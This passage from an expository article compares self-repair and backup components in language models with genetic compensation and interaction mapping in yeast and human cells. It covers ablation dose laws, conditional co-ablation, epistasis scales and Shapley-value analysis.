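In a made-up case, the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the drop, more than a third, without any other component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

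Another part of self-repair came from small sets of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. In the smaller model Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

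### Treating an ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. Earlier studies mostly compared an intact component with an ablated one. That comparison cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after the damage from a part that responds in proportion to it, so the researchers varied the damage gradually.

They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one statement true and the other false. The models had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m = (a + a')/2$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$ the difference. The dose $\lambda$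 sets the neuron's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

Solving for the dose of any replacement value $v$ gives $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Here is an example in which the model is reading the true statement, with a made-up neuron whose activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one.

| Activation | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Intact model |
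| 4 | 0 | No signal about which statement it is |
| 3 | −1 | Signal of the opposite statement |
| 0 | −4 | Zero ablation |

The scale runs opposite to the everyday sense of "dose", since 1 means no damage. In this example, zero ablation does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the neuron four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. Mean ablation can also miss the midpoint. If the average activation is 4, it gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but for a pair with activations 4.5 and 4.3, the midpoint is 4.4 and the same replacement gives a dose of −4. A standard ablation therefore gives different prompts different doses, which the experimenter hasn't chosen.

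The next step was to measure how other parts responded. At each dose, the researchers took a direction $r$ in a later part of the model, such as the output of one neuron, and replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement. Its contribution $E_r$ is the amount by which this lowers the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. They proposed that the contribution follows a straight line:

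$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the gain $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to the core. If the gain is negative, the direction is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. If the gain is positive, the direction is a relay that passes the signal on.

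Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is a counterweight. Its fitted line for true statements is $E(\lambda) = -0.404 - 0.399\lambda$. In the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), it opposes the right verdict by about 0.80. Removing the core's signal ($\lambda = 0$) halves this to 0.40, and inverting the signal ($\lambda = -1$) brings it almost to zero. If an experimenter compared only the intact model with the one at dose 0, the neuron would appear to repair 0.40 of the damage, although it still opposes the right verdict, only less strongly.

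Of 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new measurements with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model family (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average).

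Another test used the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's other heads come late enough for the core to affect them. Seven of these followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the ablation only releases an opposition that was present all along. Neither group changed the model's weights, so in both accounts the later heads follow a fixed rule, and the disagreement is about how their contribution changes as damage increases. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the damage reaches some threshold, then rise. If the opposition was already present, the contribution should start changing with the smallest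 damage.

The dose measurements suggest a gradual change. Straight lines fitted the seven heads closely, with a median $R^2$ of 0.971 and no sign of a threshold. The results from Gong and colleagues also suggest this, since the backups' response grew as the researchers removed more name movers. The backups were already adding 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, so as a group they weren't fully dormant.

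"Opposition" doesn't describe the backup heads well either, because their contribution of 0.57 favours the right name. A negative gain means only that the name movers hold a head's contribution down. The head may push against the right name and later push less, as head 10.7 does, or it may push towards the right name but less than it could. The attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues found suggest that the backup heads are the second kind. The dose law gives both kinds a negative gain, so it describes how they respond but doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

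Head 10.7 also has by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next largest. Two of the ten heads hardly responded. Another head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers added head 10.7 to the core. This suggests that much of this apparent exception came from an intermediate step through 10.7.

The evidence for a smooth response is stronger than the evidence for a straight line. The test doses lay between doses used for fitting, and a quadratic curve through the same three fitted points predicted the responses at those doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Below a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law fails. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the range where the law holds, as mean ablation of head 9.6 did for 40% of prompt pairs.

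The researchers also ran the main experiments on only one task and read the answer at a single token. They chose directions whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not be typical of the models as a whole.

The dose law also does not replace the LayerNorm explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they swapped a signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream as removing a head usually does. Their results are good evidence that some apparent self-repair is a gradual response already built into the intact model, but they do not establish this for all of it.

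### A search for backups that found none

Self-repair does not protect every behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with a thing, such as a storm. In each of four models, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

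They then removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections. This left less than a tenth of the difference in every model, while removing other sets of 20 connections did no comparable damage. To look for a backup circuit, they deleted either these core connections or the whole circuit and ran their search again on what remained. They found no strong backup either way.

One of the four models was GPT-2 small, so the same network can have effective backups for one task and apparently none for another. The search could miss some backups, because in three of the models the circuit contained 7% to 13% of all the connections, and deleting that much may also remove the routes that a backup would need. It could also miss compensation spread thinly over many parts, but removing only 20 connections made the behaviour collapse, so any such compensation was far too weak to preserve it.

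Other work also suggests that compensation depends on which part is missing. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines transformers that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN 2.5, performance often recovered after the researchers skipped or rearranged layers, but typically not when those layers were early in the network.

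### Hours in a cell, one pass in a model

Genetic compensation takes time. El-Brolosy and colleagues found that the related genes were already more active in embryos six hours after fertilization, and they measured mutant fish at 22 to 72 hours old. By then, the cells had destroyed faulty RNA and made new RNA from other genes.

After an ablation, a language model compensates within one forward pass, the single computation that takes it from input to output. The later layers apply the same weights to different inputs, and no process in the model detects the damage. Continuing to train the model after ablating a component would be closer to genetic compensation, because the weights could then change in response.

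The difference between knockouts and knockdowns does not carry over directly to neural networks, because it depends on the decay of faulty RNA. But in both fields, the way a researcher disables a part affects how the rest of the system responds. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation lowered the LayerNorm divisor on every token they examined, while resample ablation lowered it on about 91% of them.

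Interpretability researchers can measure a component's direct effect by holding every later component at its original output, then measure its total effect by letting the later components respond. Biologists can't hold the expression of every other gene constant, but they can choose a perturbation that causes less compensation, such as a knockdown or a deletion that leaves no RNA to decay.

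## Removing two parts at once

Geneticists look for compensating genes by disabling two genes in the same cell. If either gene can compensate for the loss of the other, losing both does far more harm than losing one. Single knockouts miss most of this compensation. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) notes that about 80% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes can each be deleted without killing the cell under standard laboratory conditions.

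### What counts as an interaction

To say that a double mutant is worse than expected, geneticists need an expectation. They usually measure a mutant's fitness $W$, its growth rate divided by that of a normal cell, so a healthy mutant scores 1 and a dead one 0. If two mutations act independently, each should cut growth by its own factor, and the double mutant's fitness should be the product of the two single ones. The genetic interaction, or epistasis, is the departure from that product:

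$$\varepsilon_{AB} = W_{AB} - W_A W_B.$$

Suppose mutant A has a fitness of 0.9 and mutant B a fitness of 0.8. The expected fitness of the double mutant is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If its measured fitness is 0.3, the interaction is $0.3 - 0.72 = -0.42$.

In a negative interaction, the double mutant is sicker than expected. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, where each single mutant grows almost normally but the double mutant dies. In a positive interaction, the double mutant is healthier than expected. One kind of positive interaction is suppression. *Derivation of genetic interaction networks from quantitative phenotype data* defines it strictly, as a case where disabling A does harm, disabling B alone has no effect, and disabling both removes the harm. *Genetic interaction networks* uses the word more loosely, for any double mutant healthier than the sicker of its two single mutants.

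The sign of the interaction suggests how the genes are arranged. Two genes on parallel pathways to the same essential product interact negatively because each can compensate for the loss of the other. Two genes on one pathway tend to interact positively because once the first mutation has broken the pathway, the second does no further damage. If each single mutant has a fitness of 0.8 and so does the double mutant, the interaction is $0.8 - 0.64 = +0.16$. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, two inputs to an OR gate behave like genes on parallel pathways, and two inputs to an AND gate behave like genes on one pathway.

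These readings often fail for individual pairs. Glazier and Krysan (2020), in *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans*, note that members of the same protein complex can also interact negatively. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* warns that two genes with a negative interaction may still share a pathway. Positive interactions are even less reliable. According to Usaj and colleagues, the vast majority of them in yeast do not connect genes in the same pathway, or even genes with related functions. They tend to reflect broad effects on cell division or on how the cell makes and breaks down its proteins.

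The product is also only one possible expectation. An additive rule subtracts both losses from 1, giving $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$ in the first example, and a minimum rule takes the lower of the two fitnesses, 0.8. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, compared the three rules on the yeast data. They reasoned that two genes picked at random usually have unrelated functions, so a good rule should predict most double mutants correctly. Among pairs whose healthier single mutant had a fitness of 0.72, the median error was −0.8% for the product rule, 9.8% for the additive rule and −16.8% for the minimum rule. They also showed that the product rule emerges, with small deviations, from two mathematical models of cell growth. The choice of rule does not always matter. *Genetic landscape of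 T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* reports that four different rules led to materially the same results.

### The yeast and human maps

Geneticists have tested most of the possible gene pairs in yeast. Peters (2020), in *mSphere of Influence*, describes how they automated the work. Robots mated strains carrying one mutation with strains carrying another, on plates where only offspring with both mutations could grow. Software then photographed the colonies and estimated fitness from their size. Cells cannot live without their essential genes, so the researchers used versions of these genes that fail only at high temperature.

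The resulting map covers about 23 million double mutants and about 90% of yeast genes. Usaj and colleagues count roughly 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so about 4% of the tested pairs interacted.

Much of the map's value comes from comparing whole rows. Each row is a gene's interaction profile, the list of its interactions with every other gene tested. Suppose genes A and B lie on one pathway, and C and D on a parallel one. A and B each interact negatively with C and D, so they have similar profiles and are grouped together, whether or not they interact with each other. A profile also combines thousands of measurements, so noise or an unusual mechanism affects it much less than it affects a single interaction.

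Usaj and colleagues connect two genes when their profiles have a correlation of at least 0.2. The tightest clusters in the resulting network correspond to protein complexes and pathways. These combine into larger clusters for biological processes, which group by where they occur in the cell. A gene's position in the network can suggest its function. For example, the uncharacterized gene *FYV8* falls among genes involved in folding proteins, attaching sugars to them and building the cell wall, so it may have a similar role. Some similarities between profiles are artefacts, because deleting a gene can also damage its neighbour on the chromosome. Usaj and colleagues estimate that this could affect fewer than 7% of the genes.

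A human map followed in *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* (Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026). The team used CRISPR to test about 4 million gene pairs in HAP1, a human cell line with only one copy of each chromosome, and found about 89,000 high-confidence interactions, or about 2% of the pairs. Genes with similar profiles again fell into complexes and pathways, then processes, then compartments.

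Billmann and colleagues made human cell lines that each lacked one of 222 "query" genes, then disabled 17,297 "library" genes one at a time in each line. This covers less than 3% of the roughly 150 million possible pairs of library genes. Their score is the effect of losing the library gene in the query mutant minus its effect in normal cells, both on a logarithmic scale. For five query genes, they repeated the screen with about 30 new guide RNAs per library gene and recovered both the negative and the positive interactions, so off-target cuts probably don't explain the interactions. *HEATR6*, a poorly understood gene, shared interactions with two protein-folding complexes and may help to fold parts of the cell's skeleton.

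### From fitness to damage

Interpretability researchers usually measure damage, such as a rise in loss or a fall in the logit margin. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the damage from ablating each component alone and $d_{AB}$ the damage from ablating both, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B.$$

This formula reverses the sign convention used in genetics. In the first yeast example, the fitness losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the interaction measured as damage is $+0.4$, although geneticists would call it negative. Its size is 0.4 rather than 0.42 because this formula adds the losses instead of multiplying the fitnesses. The terms "super-additive" (more damage than the sum) and "sub-additive" (less damage than the sum) avoid confusion about the sign.

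A more serious problem is that an interaction can appear or vanish when the measurement scale changes. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* gives the simplest case, in which taking logarithms of fitness turns the product rule into an additive rule. In a language model, the same thing happens between logits and probabilities. In a made-up example, two heads each add exactly 2 to the logit margin between the right name and a wrong one. The margin is 4 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one, and the probability is that of the right name when only the two names compete.

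| Condition | Easy: margin | Easy: probability | Hard: margin | Hard: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| One head ablated | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both heads ablated | 0 | 0.500 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Interaction (as damage) | 0 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |

The heads show no interaction on either prompt when we measure the margin. They look like backups for each other on the easy prompt and like steps on one pathway on the hard prompt when we use probability instead, even though nothing about the heads differs between prompts or measures.

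*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that this is general. If effects add up on one scale, any non-linear rescaling will create interactions, which will be detectable in a large enough dataset. Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the measurements. For example, if removing A helps when B is present but harms when B is absent, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal.

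When interactions depend on the scale, it seems sensible to borrow the yeast criterion and choose a scale on which most pairs of components do not interact. Logits are a good first candidate in a transformer, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and only the final rescaling separates that sum from the logits. Researchers can also plot the measured results of many joint ablations against the additive predictions. In simulations, *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* found that a non-linear scale makes all the points on such a plot follow one curve, while specific interactions scatter them.

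### Conditional co-ablation

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small provide a clear example of super-additive damage. Gong and colleagues report that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become important only after others have been removed. It generalizes the search that first revealed the backups.

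The researcher first supplies a primary set $S$, here the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ already removed. If $z_0$ is the intact model's list of logits and $z_M$ the list after ablating the set $M$, the two effects of head $u$ are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}.$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

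$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

To measure the size of a change $v$ in the logits, Gong and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and the average runs over prompts and positions. This is the variance of the change across tokens, with likely tokens counting most. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities alone, and the measure correctly gives it a size of zero.

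The design is almost the same as the HAP1 screen. The model without its name movers is the query mutant, the other heads are the library, and the method compares each head's effect in the mutant with its effect in the intact model. When $S$ contains only one head $s$, the difference between the two effects is exactly the pairwise interaction:

$$\delta_{u|s} - \delta_u = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s.$$

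With three heads in $S$, the difference is the sum of seven interactions that involve $u$: three with one name mover, three with two name movers, and one with all three. Gong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a set of any size. The method measures the combined result of these interactions with only two ablations per head, but it can't be used to tell which of them matter. Unlike the HAP1 score, it compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction, so a head whose harmful influence grows can score as highly as a backup.

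Why not just look for backups in the intact model? Gong and colleagues prove that in the extreme case the information isn't there. Let the output contain a signal of strength

$$q + (1-q)\,a,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, and $a$ is the activation of a backup, normally 1. An irrelevant head also has an activation of 1, but does not appear in the formula. The table shows the strength of the signal in each condition.

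| | Primary set present | Primary set removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Backup ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head ablated | 1 | 1 |

With the primary set present, the backup and the irrelevant head have the same activation, and ablating either changes nothing. A small change to either activation also has no effect, because the backup's activation is multiplied by $1 - q = 0$. Any score that uses only these three facts about a head must give both heads the same value. Only the right-hand column distinguishes them. The proof does not cover scores that examine the weights or compare heads with one another.

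On the Mary-and-John task, Gong and colleagues used conditional co-ablation to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set, then checked where the eight known backups fell. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, because heads that were important all along also rank highly by that measure.

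The result depends on removing the right heads. To test whether any serious damage would bring out the same heads, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did, how far they moved the output and how deep they lay in the network. With these sets as $S$, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. LayerNorm does not explain the result either, since holding its divisors at their normal values raised the AUC to 0.983.

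The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates the difference from intact-state scores, because a score based on whether heads are active together (co-activation) reached 0.93 without removing anything. Because this score compares heads with one another, the proof does not cover it. However, its top eight heads were poor substitutes for the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated these heads along with the name movers, the margin was 1.79 away from the result of ablating the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads and 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation.

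The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their original outputs. Holding these heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight documented backups were held instead. The method may therefore have found some compensating heads missing from the documented list.

Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with directly measured repair in 12 cases covering four kinds of mechanism. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.123. They also used the method to choose extra induction heads in eight other models. Its choices beat random heads in all eight, but beat each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires a known primary set, so it can only extend a circuit that has already been partly identified.

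### What pair and triplet ablations have found

In other models, the results of joint ablation range from extreme super-additivity to almost complete cancellation.

| Model | Parts ablated together | Joint effect divided by sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name movers and backups | 1.9 |
| DNABERT-2 | Two MLP output rows | 72 |
| SmolLM2 | Top-ranked and second-ranked rows | 1.10 |
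| SmolLM2 | Top-ranked and fourth-ranked rows | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2 | Second-ranked and fourth-ranked rows | 0.007 |
| Geneformer | Pairs of features | 0.74 |
| Geneformer | Triplets of features | 0.59 |

Tzanakakis and colleagues found that ablating one high-gain row in DNABERT-2 raised the model's loss by 0.0218, and ablating another in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.04, which gives an interaction of 2.01. Researchers who ablated only one row at a time would have dismissed both. The interaction depends strongly on how much the rows are reduced, since halving both instead of deleting them gave an interaction of only 0.0528.

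To see whether interactions mattered beyond this pair, the researchers ablated various combinations of ten rows and tried to predict the loss. A rule that added up a fitted effect for each row explained 58% of the variance in held-out combinations. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79%, and the largest of these terms belonged to the same two rows. This is good evidence against simple additivity, but neither rule allows for a nonlinear relationship between total damage and loss. A loss that stays flat until total damage passes some threshold and then climbs steeply would produce some of the same pattern without any special relationship between the two rows.

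In SmolLM2, ablating the fourth-ranked row alone raised the loss by 287.2%, ablating the second-ranked row alone raised it by 2.2%, and ablating both raised it by 2.1%. Ablating the second row therefore removes nearly all the harm from ablating the fourth, which geneticists call suppression. A curved scale cannot explain this result, because ablating the fourth row raises the loss only when the second is present, and that would remain true under any rescaling that preserves order.

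Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a bug, because failing to restore the weights between tests could produce the same numbers. They rewrote the experiment independently and got identical values. They also ruled out the simplest explanation, that the two rows push in opposite directions and cancel, because the rows' weights were more closely aligned than those of any other pair among the 200 largest rows in the layer. They offer no mechanism. The other two pairs in the table share a row with this one and lie in the same layer, yet one is mildly super-additive and the other mildly sub-additive, so the layer alone does not determine the sign of the interaction.

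Individual neurons seem to interact less. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, studied neurons that influence whether a chatbot refuses a request. They measured refusal by the gap between the logits of refusing and complying words. They ablated 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, each with neurons in different layers. If the interactions were systematic, their sum on a prompt should track how far the single-neuron effects fell short there. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the interactions were noise rather than a coherent correction. But they used only 16 prompts, so a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

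They also argue that the effects of ablating two neurons in the same MLP layer must add exactly, because both neurons receive the same input and ablating one cannot change the other's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the departure from additivity was smaller within a layer (6.4% of the joint effect) than between layers (25.9%). But the argument applies only to the neurons' activations, and later layers respond non-linearly to the combined change. The interacting rows in DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 also lie within single layers, where ablating one row leaves the layer's input unchanged.

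A simpler reason why these neurons might not resemble the GPT-2 backups is how they were chosen. Liu and colleagues tested pairs among the 20 or 30 neurons that their method ranked as most important individually, and a dormant backup would not have ranked that high.

Results from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene expression of about 100 million single cells, appear to show the opposite of backup behaviour. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated groups of Geneformer's sparse autoencoder features, mostly ones related to the same biological pathway. An earlier experiment on 20 pairs had found no super-additive effects. For eight triplets, he measured 5,000 effects on later features, of which 94.1% were sub-additive and 0.14% were super-additive. In most triplets, removing the third feature had almost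 no further effect once the other two were gone.

Kendiukhov calls this sub-additive damage redundancy, meaning that the features carry overlapping information. The term is easy to misread, because removing two parts that back each other up causes super-additive damage. Geneticists expect sub-additive damage when the parts are steps on one pathway. That explanation fits the design, since each triplet contained one feature from an early layer, one from a middle layer and one from a later layer, and ablating the early feature may already disrupt the others. But the one triplet that mixed two pathways was just as sub-additive as the rest, so the ratio does not identify shared pathways.

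The measure itself also favours sub-additivity. For three features, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where each $d$ is a standardized effect on a later feature. The absolute values discard the signs. If two features have effects of $+0.8$ and $-0.3$ that add up perfectly to $+0.5$, the corresponding ratio for a pair is $0.5/1.1 \approx 0.45$, and the pair looks strongly sub-additive. Effects on later features can easily have opposite signs, so some of the apparent sub-additivity may come from this formula. Recomputing the results with signed effects would show how much.

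The interactions show no typical sign across these studies, partly because the researchers chose components in such different ways. Gong and colleagues started from a known set of backups, Liu and colleagues from individually strong neurons, and Kendiukhov from features with related labels. None tested every pair in a model or a random sample of pairs, so their results cannot show how common interactions are. The figure of about 4% for yeast comes from testing pairwise combinations of nearly all its genes.

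### What a full map of a model would cost

It is feasible to test every pair of attention heads. Gong and colleagues report how long it takes to ablate every head once on 48 prompts with a single GPU, and scaling up that figure gives a rough estimate of the time needed for every pair.

| Model and components | Number of pairs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 144 heads | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
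| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons | 679 million | 5 months |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons | 105 billion | nearly 600 years |

The map of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would contain far fewer pairs than the yeast map and would not require growing any yeast. Pairs of features are harder to map. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours on a laptop to ablate 4,065 features one at a time from one layer of Geneformer, using 20 cells. At that rate, ablating every pair of those features would take about four years.

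One possible shortcut is to score pairs of components without running the model on any text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds. The score measures how closely the directions one component writes to the residual stream match those a later component reads. The resulting map grouped heads into communities, and ablating one of these removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated text. But the map shows possible communication, which is not the same as interaction. Two components that back each other up can work in parallel without passing anything between them, so they may have no strong connection on the map.

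An ablation map would be most useful for grouping components by their interaction profiles, meaning how each one interacts with the others when both are removed. Heads with similar profiles would probably belong to the same functional unit, even if nobody had identified its task. Researchers could test this on the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, where the name-mover heads should have similar profiles. They could also store the logits from every run and compute the interactions on several scales afterwards, to see which interactions depend on the choice of scale. This is harder in yeast, where experiments often record only colony size.

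The profiles would still describe one set of prompts and one kind of ablation. A yeast map also depends on the conditions in which the colonies grow, but growth combines many cellular functions into one measure. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its average loss on varied text, but a backup that matters only in sentences like the one about Mary and John would hardly affect it.

For small models, a full pairwise map of heads takes little enough compute to be worth making. For neurons and features, the HAP1 design looks more practical: disable a few well-chosen query components or sets, then scan everything else. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of components, rather than its square. Conditional co-ablation already works this way, and using sets as queries avoids a weakness of pairwise maps. Removing one name mover leaves the other two in place, and the backups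 respond more strongly as more of the three are removed. A map made by removing at most two heads at a time could therefore miss most of what the backups do.

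## Removing many parts in random combinations

Testing larger combinations soon becomes impossible, because a system with $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets. Five genes give 32 combinations of knockouts, which a laboratory can manage. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give about $2 \times 10^{43}$. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* notes that geneticists can rarely run the full set of experiments. Researchers in both fields therefore measure a sample of combinations and assume that only a few of the possible effects are large, an assumption called sparsity.

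### Pooling perturbations in cells

Disabling genes in random combinations can reduce the number of experiments needed, even when a biologist only wants to know each gene's individual effect. Suppose 5 of 1,000 genes affect how fast a cell grows. Disabling one gene per experiment takes 1,000 experiments, and growth doesn't change in 995 of them. If each experiment disables a random handful of genes instead, each measurement gives information about many genes. According to compressed sensing, a theory from signal processing, the number of experiments then needs to grow only in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of genes that have an effect and $n$ is the total number of genes. Researchers usually estimate the effects with the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of their absolute sizes and so sets most of them to zero.

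Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, tried this on 598 genes in human immune cells responding to a bacterial molecule. They used Perturb-seq, which disrupts genes in a pool of cells and then reads the RNA of individual cells. In one version, they put several guide RNAs into the same cell. In the other, most cells had a single guide, but they loaded several cells into one droplet, which the sequencer reads as a single sample.

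A screen with pooled guides cost about a third as much as a conventional one, and a screen with pooled cells cost about an eighth as much. The pooled screens were smaller and detected fewer effects, but the effects they detected agreed well with those in the conventional screens, with correlations of 0.80 for pooled guides and 0.92 for pooled cells.

Pooling guides works only if the effects of several perturbations in one cell roughly add up (here, on a logarithmic scale). The correlation of 0.80 suggests that they usually do. Only guide pooling can reveal interactions, because pooling cells leaves each perturbation in a separate cell. Yet among the 178,503 possible pairs of genes, Yao and colleagues found no individually significant interaction, even with a lenient threshold. To detect interactions, they had to group the genes by known function and average over groups of responding genes.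 They then found interactions among the members of three functional groups. Guide pooling made single effects much more efficient to measure, but there was still far too little data to map interactions.

### Sharing the credit between two heads

When an experiment removes many parts at once, the importance of each part depends on which others are present. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and let $v(S)$ be its performance when only the heads in $S$ are intact. Here are three ways the heads might work together.

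| Intact heads | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two cases are an OR gate and an AND gate, and single ablations miss both heads of the OR gate. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, avoids this. It starts with no parts, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much performance rises when each part arrives. It then averages over all $n!$ orders:

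$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_R \big[ v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R)) \big],$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in order $R$. When either head is enough, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each head comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets ½.

The Shapley value is the only rule with the following four properties for dividing a system's performance among its parts. The shares add up to the performance of the whole system. Interchangeable parts get equal shares. A part that never adds anything gets zero. If the performance measure is a sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those.

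The Shapley value gives each of two heads ½ when either one is enough, when both are necessary, and when their equal contributions add. A researcher who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two heads that back each other up from two that depend on each other.

### From lesion studies to language models

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis estimates these values from experiments that cover only some of the combinations. Alon Keinan and colleagues developed it and tried it on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) then applied it to genes and to worm neurons.

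The genetic data covered five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. The laboratory had measured 21 of the 32 combinations. Kaufman and colleagues trained a regression model on these, predicted the other 11, and computed Shapley values from the full set. When they held out one measured combination at a time, the model explained 79.6% of the variance. For the worms, they had data for only 31 of the 256 combinations of eight neuron pairs. They argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel in the average. This is true only if the predictions are not consistently too high or too low.

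The two most important yeast genes were *RAD18* and *REV3*. The researchers also wrote survival as a sum of terms, each of which counts only when a particular set of genes is present, and kept only the largest terms. *RAD18* appears in every one of them, so in this simplified description the other genes have no effect on survival without it. The researchers could not have learned this from the Shapley values alone. In the worms, the ASH pair of neurons had a negative Shapley value, meaning that the animals were better, on average, at finding the attractant without it.

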